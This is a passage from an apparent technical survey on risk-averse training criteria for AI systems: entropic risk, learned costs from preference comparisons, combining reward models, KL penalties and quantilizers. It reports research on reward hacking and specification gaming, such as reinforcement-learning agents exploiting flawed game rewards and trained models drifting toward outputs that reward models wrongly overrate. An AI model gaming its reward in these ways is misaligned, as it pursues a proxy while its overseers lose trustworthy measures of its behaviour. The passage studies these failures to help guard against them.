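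*Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2020) describes a scheme with one risk parameter within groups and another across them, and all three placements are special cases of it. Setting the two parameters equal gives the pooled criterion. If the across-group parameter is zero, the exponential applies only within each prompt, and if the within-group parameter is zero, it applies only across the prompts' harm rates. A report that gives a single λ for a language model is therefore incomplete unless it also states where the exponential is applied.

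### Costs learned from comparisons

Developers often have no ratings at all, only comparisons in which a person read two answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. The usual way to turn these into costs is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the person picks answer A as the worse of the two with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(cost of A − cost of B))),

and training finds the costs that best fit the recorded choices.

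Only the difference between the costs appears in this formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding any constant to all the costs for a prompt does not change the fit, and that the constant can differ between prompts. It therefore describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device. These constants are harmless when the exponential applies within each prompt, and also when the criterion is the average, because they then add the same amount to every policy's score. But if the designer pools all outputs, a constant b multiplies that prompt's exponentials by exp(λb). At λ = 5, an arbitrary offset of one unit multiplies a prompt's weight by about 148.

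One could fix the offsets by subtracting the cost of a refusal from every other cost for the same prompt. This assumes that refusing is equally bad for every prompt, which is doubtful when some prompts are medical emergencies.

The unit of cost also depends on how noisy the labellers' judgements are. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one by setting the scale of this noise to 1. One unit of cost is then the gap at which people judge the costlier output to be worse 73 percent of the time. If the same people worked more carefully and halved their noise, all the fitted gaps would double. A developer who kept λ fixed would then have a criterion twice as risk-averse, even though nobody's view of the harms had changed.

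*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates labellers of different quality by multiplying the true difference by a parameter before applying this formula. When the parameter is zero, the labels are random, and as it grows, they become perfect. According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation*, perfect, noiseless labels reveal little more than the order of two outcomes, whereas labels with exactly the assumed noise also reveal how far apart the outcomes are, given unlimited data.

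Fitting the cost to preference comparisons is a serious problem when some outputs are catastrophic. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, compare correcting an obvious spelling error with correcting dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone prefers the corrected answer in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. The fitted cost therefore measures how reliably people notice that an answer is worse, and an exponential criterion magnifies that quantity instead of harm.

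Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm that uses only such comparisons can always pick the best model. Their proof uses two models and two prompts, with each model better on a different prompt. Two people agree on the better answer to each prompt but disagree on which prompt matters more. Both people produce the same comparisons, so the algorithm picks the same model for both, which is the wrong choice for one of them.

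Their remedy is to ask people how much they would pay for the better answer. They collected more than 25,000 such judgements, which took labellers about 6 to 10 percent longer than plain comparisons. Costs fitted to these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 percent less squared error than costs fitted to comparisons. In a test with pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, training on the amounts favoured the labeller's preferred model in 90 percent of cases, against 83 percent for training on comparisons.

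Measuring cost in money gives λ a unit, which an exponential criterion needs. However, Whitfill and Slocum suggest dividing each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation to make labellers comparable. They justify this with a theorem that rescaling leaves the ranking by average reward unchanged, but the theorem does not extend to entropic risk, because rescaling changes the effective λ. The data are also far from catastrophic. In their example of a high valuation, the worse answer was a spreadsheet error message. The payments were also hypothetical.

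### Clipped scores and errors in the cost model

Learned costs can take extreme values, so developers may clip them at some maximum K to keep training stable. K then acts like the top rating on a judge's scale, and the rarest harm that noticeably affects the criterion has a probability of about exp(−λK). With K = 5, raising λ from 1 to 3 lowers this probability to about one in 3 million, but it gives more weight to costs just below K. Clipping also removes any incentive to make a catastrophe less severe if its cost stays above K. In this example, reducing an output's cost from 50 to 6 would not improve a policy's score.

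Errors in the cost model have a less obvious effect. Suppose the true cost of an output is the model's score plus an independent normal error with mean zero and variance σ². The average of exp(λ × error) is exp(λ²σ²/2), so taking the logarithm and dividing by λ gives

entropic risk of the true cost = entropic risk of the score + λσ²/2.

If σ is the same for all outputs, the extra term is a constant and the ranking stays the same. If the cost model is less certain about some outputs than others, each output's score effectively rises by λ/2 times its error variance. At λ = 20, an error of σ = 0.05 adds 0.025 and an error of σ = 0.3 adds 0.9, so an output with a score of 0 and the larger error is treated as if it scored 0.9, almost the worst possible. An exponential criterion therefore discourages outputs that the cost model knows little about, but only if the designer has an estimate of σ for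 each output and includes it.

If a judge's score is the true cost plus random noise, the noise adds the same λσ²/2 term to the measured entropic risk, although the outputs are no more harmful. Tilting then shifts weight to answers whose cost the judge overstated, and the average overstatement under the tilted weights is λσ². With λ = 20 and σ = 0.1, that is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of the training goes into avoiding harmless answers.

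Neither effect helps when the cost model confidently scores a catastrophe as harmless, and no λ can correct that error. Adding the normal error term with σ = 0.1 to a score of 0 changes little, because under that term an error of 1 or more has a probability of about 10⁻²³.

A designer could assume a cruder kind of error, in which an output with a score of 0 has a one-in-a-million chance of being a catastrophe of cost 1. At λ = 20 this adds 0.31 to the output's effective cost. But adding roughly the same amount to every harmless-looking output barely changes the ranking. The adjustment helps only if something distinguishes the suspicious outputs from the rest, such as a second cost model that scores them differently.

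### Calibrating machine scores to human judgement

One can also avoid relying on the machine's scale by using its scores only to decide which answers to reject. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, do this by setting the cutoff with human ratings. They point out that machine scores have no inherent scale, and that a toxicity score of 0.85 might be unacceptable at work but fine in a historical study.

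Their method samples several answers to each of a set of prompts and has people rate them all. For any cutoff, it discards the answers with machine scores at or above the cutoff and records the worst human rating among those that remain, or zero if none do. Lowering the cutoff never raises this worst rating. The method then estimates the CVaR of the worst ratings across prompts, adds a margin for sampling error, and chooses the highest cutoff such that the result is below a target α at that cutoff and every lower one. In use, the system samples answers until one scores below the cutoff.

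The method guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, that the CVaR of the human ratings is at most α. This holds however badly the machine's scores match human judgement, because a poor match only makes the cutoff stricter, so that more answers are rejected. The main version's guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it becomes exact as the number of calibration prompts grows. Two more conservative versions use bounds that hold for any sample size. All versions require new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts.

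Chen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B with 10,000 prompts designed to draw out toxic text, using 60 percent for calibration and the rest for testing. Because human ratings are expensive, they used an existing toxicity classifier, Detoxify, in place of human raters, and used versions of it retrained on biased data as the machine raters. The rank correlation between the machine scores and the stand-in human scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. They set targets between 0.15 and 0.35 for the CVaR, the average score over the worst half, quarter or tenth of prompts. All versions of the method kept the CVaR at or below its target on the test prompts. The main version came closest to the targets and needed the fewest samples per accepted answer, and the number of samples fell as the machine scores became more accurate.

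These are targets for common toxicity. As we saw, CVaR is barely affected by a one-in-a-million harm, so a system could meet any of the targets and still produce a catastrophe. The guarantee covers CVaR and other weighted averages of quantiles, but not entropic risk. However, earlier conformal methods control the expected value of a loss, and exp(λ × rating) is a bounded loss when ratings are bounded, so those methods should work for an exponential criterion. They would need far more data, because a sample without catastrophes provides little information about entropic risk. With no catastrophes among 6,000 calibration prompts, the 95 percent upper limit on entropic risk at λ = 20 is still 0.62.

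## Combining several candidate costs

Calibrating a machine's scores to human ratings assumes that the human ratings agree. Often they don't. A developer may also have several cost models, or several hypotheses about what users want, and no way to tell which is right. The exponential formula can combine them. Let c₁ to c_N be the costs that N candidates (raters, cost models or hypotheses) assign to one output. The combined cost is

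(1/λ) log[(exp(λc₁) + … + exp(λc_N)) / N].

This is entropic risk with the output held fixed and the average taken over the candidate costs. Suppose nine of ten raters give an answer a cost of 0 and the tenth gives it a cost of 1.

| λ | Mean | Combined cost | Maximum | Tenth rater's share of the tilted weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 | 94% |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.88 | 1 | almost 100% |

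By the log(1/p) rule, a single dissenter among ten raters starts to count when λ times the cost that rater assigns reaches log 10, or about 2.3. For a one-in-a-million output, λ times the cost must reach about 13.8. If λ is large enough for such rare outputs, combining the raters' costs with the same λ comes close to taking their maximum. A designer may therefore want a smaller λ for disagreement among raters than for randomness in the outputs.

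Disagreement is also easier to measure, since all ten ratings are available. But the raters are a sample. If one user in a thousand would raise an objection, a panel of ten will miss it about 99 percent of the time.

### Raters first or outputs first

A policy produces many outputs, so the designer also has to average over those, and the order matters. Consider three policies with the same average cost of 0.1. Under "scattered objections", each of ten raters gives a cost of 1 to a different tenth of the outputs. Under "one unhappy rater", a single rater gives every output a cost of 1. Under "unanimous objections", all ten raters give a cost of 1 to the same tenth. At λ = 5 the scores are:

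| Method | Scattered objections | One unhappy rater | Unanimous objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average each rater's costs over outputs, then combine raters | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Combine raters on each output, then average over outputs | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Pool all pairs of rater and output | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Averaging each rater's costs over outputs before combining them across raters protects people whom the system consistently serves badly. Combining the raters' costs on each output first penalises every contested output, even if all the raters do equally well overall. This second order never gives a lower score than the first, because the combined cost is a convex function of the individual costs.

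Neither order gives extra weight to a rare output that every rater considers terrible. If all ten raters give a one-in-a-million harm a cost of 1, it adds 0.000001 to the score in both cases, whatever λ is. With pooling, the score at λ = 20 is 0.31, and it is still 0.20 if only one of the ten raters recognises the harm. The pooled criterion can therefore penalise a catastrophe that is both rare and disputed, but only if the sample contains it.

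### Hedging over reward functions

In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine a designer who writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, but forgets that the robot might meet lava. They treat the written reward function as evidence of what the designer wants. A candidate reward function is plausible if it also gives a high score to the behaviour that the written one produces in training. Training contained no lava, so candidates that penalise lava heavily are as plausible as candidates that ignore it.

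Averaging over the candidates would discard this information, because the expected cost is the same as the cost under the average candidate. Suppose lava is equally likely to have a cost of 1 or a cost of −1, meaning that it is good. The average is 0, so a robot that minimises average cost drives straight through. The combined cost at λ = 1 is 0.43, so a robot that minimises combined cost would accept a detour with a cost of up to 0.43 to avoid the lava.

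Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the extreme version, in which the robot samples candidate reward functions and takes the route with the best worst case across them. In their grid-world tests, this robot avoided lava far better than one that optimized the reward as written, even when it had only raw sensor readings and no built-in lava detector. It did worse when a classifier had already sorted the terrain into the familiar types.

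They also had to choose whether to take the worst case over the whole route or at each step. Suppose one candidate cost assigns 1 to each step on sand and another assigns 1 to each step on ice. For a route with one step on each, the worst candidate over the whole route gives a total of 1, while taking the worst candidate at each step gives 2. The step-by-step version was substantially more robust in their tests, and they suspect this was because they sampled candidates. The whole-route version needs a single sampled candidate that penalises every dangerous terrain, and the sample may not include one.

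Such a robot avoids everything unfamiliar, including a giant pot of gold in their example. They suggested asking the designer about the uncertain cases. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) followed that suggestion, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combined the questions with cautious planning. In grid-world tests, the cautious planner earned less reward than an ordinary one while the true reward was still uncertain, but its results varied less.

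### Choosing among answers that raters dispute

*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, ICML, 2026) uses the exponential average over raters to choose among a language model's answers, without changing the model. The model generates a fixed pool of answers to each prompt, raters score them, and the method picks the answer with the lowest combined cost. The paper works with satisfaction, which is cost with the sign reversed.

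The dual formula connects this to KL-robust optimisation. The adversary now changes the weight on each rater, and putting all the weight on one of ten raters incurs a penalty of 2.3/λ. The chosen answer does best against this adversary.

One version of the method also caps the risk premium, which is the gap between the combined cost and the mean. In the ten-rater example at λ = 5, the premium is 0.45. The cap gives a developer an explicit limit on disagreement, but it can select an answer that no rater prefers. Suppose all ten raters give a bland answer a cost of 0.6, while nine of them give a divisive answer a cost of 0 and the tenth gives it 0.6. No rater prefers the bland answer, but a cap of 0.1 excludes the divisive one, which has a premium of 0.15 at λ = 5. Without the cap, the method would choose the divisive answer.

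Another version collects all answers whose combined cost is within ε of the lowest and picks the one with the least disagreement. Zou and colleagues compared these rules with choosing the answer with the highest mean score, using human ratings of answers to MT-Bench, a set of conversational test questions.

| Rule | Mean rating | Standard deviation across raters | Mean over worst tenth of prompts |
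|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | 7.56 | 0.67 | 6.73 |
| Entropic | 7.84 | 0.60 | 7.36 |
| Entropic with cap | 7.83 | 0.58 | 7.46 |
| Entropic, then least disagreement | 8.08 | 0.55 | 7.62 |

On the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, the plain entropic rule raised the mean rating from 7.62 to 8.18 and the mean over the worst 10% from 6.10 to 7.43.

The cautious rule raised the average, which is surprising because choosing the answer with the highest mean score would give the highest average if the scores were accurate. Part of the gain probably comes from avoiding answers whose high scores were mistakes. This fits another result in *DARC*, that establishing an answer's quality takes more ratings when raters disagree about it.

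Most developers can't collect many ratings for each answer. Zou and colleagues instead reworded each answer several times and measured how much a reward model's score varied. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement. With answers from a Llama model on the same benchmark, the entropic rule reduced the variation from 6.50 to 5.41 and the mean reward from 4.53 to 4.46. None of these tests involved catastrophes. Even the worst tenth of prompts had an average human rating above 6 under every rule.

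### Training on several objectives

The candidates can also be objectives that all matter, such as accuracy, completeness and clarity. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, train language models on medical questions with between 5 and 17 yes-or-no criteria per question. For each question the model writes 16 answers. An existing method, GDPO, rescales the scores on each criterion to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the 16 answers, then averages over criteria. A dangerous omission can therefore disappear behind clear writing. RVPO replaces the average of the rescaled scores Z₁ to Z_M with

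A = −(1/k) log[(exp(−kZ₁) + … + exp(−kZ_M)) / M].

If the cost is −Z, then A is the negative of the combined cost, with k in place of λ. A is a soft minimum of the M scores. The earlier bounds on entropic risk imply that A lies between the lowest score, m, and m + log(M)/k, so it approaches m as k grows.

For small k, the earlier expansion of entropic risk gives A ≈ μ − kσ²/2, where μ and σ² are the mean and variance across criteria. This is why Montero and colleagues describe the method as penalising variance.

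A can exceed the worst score by at most log(M)/k, which limits how much good scores can offset a bad one. With 17 criteria, this limit is 5.7 standard deviations at k = 0.5 and 1.4 at k = 2. Montero and colleagues raised k from 0.5 to 2 during training.

They also tried using the variance formula directly, as μ − σ², but this score can fall when one criterion improves. If two criteria both score 0 and one rises to 3, μ − σ² falls from 0 to −0.75, whereas the soft minimum at k = 2 rises from 0 to 0.35.

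The table gives the trained models' scores on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health questions. Each entry shows the average over five training runs, first for the best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and, after the slash, for the end of training.

| Model size (parameters) | Average (GDPO) | Soft minimum (RVPO) | Strict minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 0.178 / 0.111 | 0.180 / 0.154 | 0.180 / 0.136 |
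| 7 billion | 0.192 / 0.022 | 0.214 / 0.152 | 0.190 / 0.041 |
| 14 billion | 0.207 / 0.042 | 0.254 / 0.217 | 0.243 / 0.157 |

The soft minimum's main advantage was a smaller decline in performance late in training. The comparison with GDPO somewhat overstates the soft minimum's benefit, because a simpler method, in which the judge gives one overall score, reached 0.196 and 0.160 at 7 billion parameters. Montero and colleagues also chose the schedule for k using HealthBench results at that size, though they kept it unchanged for the other two sizes. In a separate task that required calling software tools correctly and in the right format, RVPO learned the format sooner than GDPO but ended with about the same accuracy.

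*C-MORAL* (2026) uses a similar soft minimum to train a language model to design molecules that must each meet several requirements at once.

### When one candidate outweighs the rest

In the ten-rater example at λ = 20, the combined cost of the disputed answer is 0.885. The criterion therefore ranks an answer to which all ten raters give a cost of 0.88 above the disputed one. Choosing that answer raises the cost by 0.88 for each of nine raters and lowers it by 0.12 for the tenth. That may be right if the tenth rater is the only toxicologist on the panel, but the formula gives the same influence to an eccentric rater or a faulty cost model.

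A broken cost model that returns 1 for every output doesn't change how the other nine rank the outputs, but it almost erases the differences in combined cost between outputs. At λ = 20, if the nine working models raise an output's cost from 0 to 0.5, the combined cost rises by only 0.00002. Almost any gain in helpfulness would then outweigh that increase.

Montero and colleagues replaced the verdicts on one criterion with coin flips to see how much influence that criterion would gain. Its weight rose to 2.1 times an equal share under the strict minimum, but only 1.2 times under RVPO. HealthBench scores hardly changed under either rule. Coin flips are a mild test because a model in training cannot learn to exploit them, whereas it could exploit a judge that systematically favours some feature of the text.

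A designer who trusts some candidates more than others can replace the equal weights 1/N with probabilities. The log(1/p) rule then applies to hypotheses, so at λ = 5, with costs capped at 1, any hypothesis less probable than about one in 150 has little effect on the combined cost. Without a cap, an absurd hypothesis can dominate if it assigns an enormous cost. At λ = 1, a hypothesis with probability one in ten billion and a cost of 1,000 produces a combined cost of about 977.

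Candidates therefore need a common scale, including a common zero. The arbitrary offsets in costs learned from comparisons, discussed earlier, can differ between reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the minimum across models is then meaningless, so they add a term to the training objective that pulls the scores towards zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the same problem with their robot. If every candidate gives some action a value of zero merely by convention, a worst-case planner picks that action unless all the candidates prefer another. The researchers got the best results by measuring each candidate's reward relative to typical behaviour in training.

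The costs also need to be in comparable units. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that a common training method, when it adds up several rewards, favours the ones that vary most, and proposes rescaling each by its variance. RVPO also rescales, but rescaling discards information about severity. If one of 16 answers fails a criterion, its rescaled score is nearly four standard deviations below the mean, whether it omitted a greeting or recommended a fatal dose. If all 16 fail, they all score 0. Montero and colleagues note that priority weights cancel out if the developer applies them before rescaling. The developer therefore has to apply them afterwards, and rescaling doesn't remove the need to choose them.

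### Errors that all candidates share

If every candidate gives a harmful output a cost of 0, the combined cost is 0 at every λ, because the adversary in the dual formula can only shift weight among the existing candidates.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can detect an error that all the judges share. If ten judges score an output 0, the output may be harmless, or it may have a cost of 1 that every judge missed. The scores are identical in both cases, so any calculation based only on them, including any measure of disagreement, gives the same result.

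Language models often make the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that nine models from seven families were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Because of this overlap, the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Established ways of reweighting the votes, even with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have had.

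*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that checking how often pairs of judges fail together isn't enough either, because it doesn't determine how often they all fail together. Suppose three judges each fail half the time and every pair is uncorrelated. If the judges are independent, all three fail together one time in eight, but the same pairwise figures are consistent with their failing together one time in four, or never. In Chen's data, 67 models all failed on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The 5.2 percent figure rests on only 17 problems.

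Training can push a system towards errors that all the combined reward models share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining five separately pretrained reward models worked better than using one. With the combined reward, however, the share of an assistant's answers that contained lists rose to about half, compared with about 8 percent in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All five reward models gave these changes higher scores, so combining them did not prevent the changes.

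More cautious ways of combining judges have shown little advantage in such tests. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did as well as any other rule and that the minimum was generally worse. Afrin and Shihab compared six rules for choosing the best of 32 answers to school mathematics problems, and none clearly beat the mean, though the model solved only 3 percent of the problems. Neither comparison included the exponential rule or concerned catastrophes, where a single correct objection may matter far more.

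Detecting a shared error requires evidence from outside the panel, such as an exact check of the answer. Afrin and Shihab use two outside measures of quality, whose errors are unrelated, to derive a limit on the error that remains after combining the judges. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was too loose to be useful, and they estimate a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

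## When the true cost is revealed after the policy is chosen

The rules for combining candidate costs need a list of candidates, and they do not protect against a harm that every candidate misses. A designer can instead drop the list and treat the true cost as the choice of a hypothetical opponent. The designer picks a policy π, and the opponent examines it and then picks a single cost C that makes the policy's average cost, E_π[C], as high as possible. If that average cost is tolerable, the policy's average cost is tolerable under every cost the opponent could have picked, which may include the true one.

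Without a limit on the costs the opponent can choose, every policy does equally badly, because every policy produces some output with positive probability and the opponent can give that output an arbitrarily large cost. *How Useful is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses human demonstrations to set the limit. Carey splits the true cost into a known part, which the designer wrote down, and a hidden part, and assumes that the demonstrations have an average hidden cost of at most k, because a teacher who forgets to mention a mistake should still not keep making it. Carey calls this task a robust reward problem.

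The demonstrations serve as the reference policy, π0. For language models, π0 is usually the base model. If the hidden cost is small under π0, it should stay small under any policy close to π0, but how small depends on how one measures closeness.

### What a KL penalty protects against

Developers who train a language model on human feedback commonly penalise the KL divergence of the trained policy from the base model. The dual formula proved earlier shows what this achieves. For any policy π and any positive λ,

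E_π[C] ≤ (1/λ)(KL(π‖π0) + log E_π0[exp(λC)]).

Only the roles have changed: training now moves the probabilities, and the opponent picks the cost.

The last term, divided by λ, is the entropic risk of C under the reference policy. For any C whose risk is at most B, the trained policy's average cost is at most B + KL/λ. In this game, entropic risk therefore describes which unknown costs the KL penalty protects against, rather than scoring the trained policy.

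For the one-in-a-million harm of cost 1, suppose training moves the policy 2 nats from π0. At λ = 20 the harm's entropic risk is 0.31, so the bound is 0.41. The bound holds at every λ, so we can choose the λ that minimizes it, about 12.3, which lowers the bound to 0.18. Some policy within 2 nats of π0 reaches that average cost.

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, start from the penalty and work out the opponent. In terms of costs, the designer minimises the average known cost plus KL(π‖π0)/λ. They prove that this is the same as minimising the average cost against an opponent who adds a change Δ(x) to the cost of each output x, subject to

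E_π0[exp(λΔ)] ≤ 1.

If the opponent changes nothing, the left-hand side is 1, so the opponent can raise the cost of one output only by lowering the cost of another. The worst change for a given policy is Δ(x) = (1/λ) log(π(x)/π0(x)), which raises the cost of the outputs that training has made more likely. Its average under π is KL(π‖π0)/λ, so the penalty equals the most this opponent can add to the average cost.

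Suppose the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time, their known costs are 0 and 1, and λ = 1. The best penalised policy gives the answer with cost 0 73 percent of the time. The opponent's worst change adds 0.38 to the cost of that answer and subtracts 0.62 from the cost of the other, so both then have cost 0.38. Brekelmans and colleagues show that, in general, the worst change gives the same cost to every output the best policy uses.

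A forgotten catastrophe only adds cost, so covering it requires a budget larger than 1. Raising the budget to exp(λB) weakens the guarantee by B. With λ = 10 and B = 0.01, the opponent can add a hidden cost of 1.16 to an output that has probability one in a million under the reference policy π0, 0.47 if the probability is one in a thousand, or 0.02 if it is one half. The penalty covers larger hidden costs on rarer outputs, but the cost it covers grows only logarithmically with rarity.

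A heavier penalty means a smaller λ, and the condition then covers more costs. As λ approaches zero, the condition becomes Carey's, which bounds the average hidden cost under the reference policy π0. In that limit the penalty is infinitely heavy and the trained policy can't differ from π0 at all. A designer who assumes only that the average is small needs some other way to keep the trained policy close to π0.

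### Quantilizers

The abstract in *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a system told to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative called the quantilizer, which ranks the reference policy's actions by known cost and samples at random from the best fraction q. With q = 1 it imitates the reference policy, and as q approaches zero it always takes the best action that the reference policy ever takes.

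A quantilizer keeps the relative probabilities of the actions in the best fraction and scales them up to a total of 1. No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times likelier than before. If the hidden cost H is never negative, each term in its average grows by at most the same factor, so

average hidden cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average hidden cost of the reference policy ≤ k/q.

This argument does not depend on the size of the worst harm or the shape of the tail, so it also holds for hidden costs with infinite entropic risk.

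Taylor also proved that no other policy does better in this game. Suppose a policy makes some action t times more likely than π0 does. The opponent can put all the hidden cost on that action, giving it a cost of k divided by its probability under π0. The reference policy's average hidden cost is then k, as the limit requires, and the new policy's is at least tk. The largest ratio t therefore determines the worst case. Among policies with no ratio above t, the quantilizer with q = 1/t has the lowest known cost, because it moves as much probability as it can onto the best actions.

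If a policy takes an action that π0 never takes, the opponent can assign that action any cost without using up the limit, and the guarantee no longer holds. Carey points out that this affects many methods that combine imitation and optimisation. A system that maximises a weighted sum of the two often settles on a single action, which has probability zero under π0 when actions vary continuously.

The best q depends on how much hidden cost the designer fears. Suppose the known costs of the reference policy's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A quantilizer then has an average known cost of q/2 and an expected hidden cost of at most k/q, where k is the expected hidden cost under the reference policy. If the designer fears a one-in-a-million harm of cost 20,000, then k = 0.02. The best choice is q = 0.2, which keeps the expected total to at most 0.2, compared with 0.52 for plain imitation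 (q = 1). With q = 0.01, the bound rises to about 2. If k is 0.5 or more, imitation has the lowest bound.

Carey also considers negative hidden costs, meaning that some actions have benefits the designer forgot to write down. If these benefits are at most c, one can add c to every hidden cost, apply the same argument and subtract c again. The limit becomes k/q + c(1 − q)/q, and the quantilizer still has the best guarantee.

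If the hidden benefits have no limit but the hidden cost is at most c, the opponent can assign cost c to every action a quantilizer might take and offset this with enormous benefits on the actions it never takes. Plain optimisation risks the same hidden cost and has a lower known cost, so it has a better guarantee than any quantilizer with q below 1. Imitation has a hidden cost of at most k, so it may do better still. If neither costs nor benefits have a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. Quantilizers therefore suit tasks in which the designer may have overlooked a disaster but not a windfall of comparable size.

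Carey tested quantilizers on three games in which the reward differed from true performance. In the first, a car had to get out of a valley, but its reward was its distance to the right. In the second, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which trapping the ball between two bumpers scored points indefinitely. In all three, standard reinforcement learning exploited the reward, and the quantilizers beat it on true performance.

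The results were much weaker when quantilizers were compared with plain imitation. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two games, including pinball, the only one of the three for which the theory gave a guarantee. One likely reason for the worse results is a shortage of data. Carey's quantilizers were networks trained to imitate the best-scoring demonstrations, and the best 1 percent of the 380 recorded pinball games is about four games.

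### Comparing the limits

Suppose the reference policy produces a catastrophe with probability one in a million. The table gives the highest probability of catastrophe a trained policy can reach under each limit. Rényi divergence of order α, which appears in two rows, is log E_π0[(π/π0)^α] divided by α − 1.

| Limit on the trained policy | Highest probability of the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No output more than 100 times likelier | 0.0001 |
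| Rényi divergence of order 4 at most log 100 | 0.001 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 at most log 100 | 0.01 |
| KL divergence at most log 100 (4.6 nats) | 0.38 |

The first and last rows repeat the calculations behind CVaR and EVaR at 1 percent, except that training now changes the probabilities. Training can make the catastrophe 380,000 times likelier and still keep the KL divergence within 4.6 nats, because the divergence is an average of the log probability ratio, which reaches 12.9 nats only in the 38 percent of cases where the catastrophe happens. A KL limit alone would have to be 0.00036 nats to guarantee a catastrophe probability of at most 0.0001, which would leave almost no room for improvement.

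Other familiar distances can be worse. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) discusses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same event. A limit of 0.01 on this distance lets a policy produce any catastrophe 1 percent of the time, even one that the reference policy never produces.

A trained policy reaches these limits only if its training rewards the catastrophe. With a KL penalty, the best policy weights each output by exp(−λ × known cost) times its probability under π0. This is the tilted distribution with the sign reversed, so outputs with low known costs gain weight. If a catastrophe has a one-in-a-million probability under π0 and a cost model mistakenly gives it a cost 13.8/λ lower than every other output's, the policy produces it half the time.

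### When the cost model's errors have heavy tails

A cost model may occasionally rate an output as far better than it is. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study how the tail of these errors affects training with a KL penalty. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. The paper uses rewards instead of costs, and defines the learned reward as the true reward plus an error X.

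The paper's first theorem applies the earlier heavy-tail problem to training. If X has a heavy tail under the base model, some policies have an arbitrarily high average X and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. Such a policy can be built by raising the probability of errors above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. The average error rises by at least about c, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

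Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x², and let c = 100. With t = one million, the policy produces errors above t once in ten thousand outputs instead of once in a trillion. This raises the average error by about 200, at a KL divergence of 0.0017 nats. With t = one billion, the average error still rises by about 200, but the divergence falls to 0.0000024 nats. The KL bound on the average error is infinite here because this tail has infinite entropic risk.

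If the true reward has light tails, its average stays close to the base model's while the learned reward goes to infinity. The word "catastrophic" is therefore slightly misleading, because the theorem describes a policy that gets a very high learned reward but is no better than the base model, rather than one that does great harm. The theorem applies to harm if the outputs that the reward model overrates are also dangerous and the true cost of that danger is heavy-tailed.

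With light-tailed errors, a small KL divergence keeps the average error small. For a normal error with standard deviation 1, the KL bound at its best λ limits the average error to √(2 × KL), or 0.14 at a divergence of 0.01 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty raises the average true reward without limit.

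Independence matters a great deal here. In their counterexample, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of true reward. Yet nearly all outputs with a very high learned reward are mediocre ones with a large positive error, so their average true reward approaches zero.

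They get similar results for a system that, like a quantilizer, picks at random among outputs whose learned reward exceeds a threshold. If the error in the learned reward is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward falls back to the base model's as the threshold rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would then still have its limit on hidden cost, but its average true reward would be little better than the base model's.

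Kwa and colleagues also scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two open reward models. They used the larger one, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The rewards for the Llama text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

Since sampling rarely reaches the far tail, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. The best one had a probability of about exp(−1,340) under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would be 13.35 nats from the base model and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The search showed no sign of the enormous gains at a small distance from the base model that the theorem requires.

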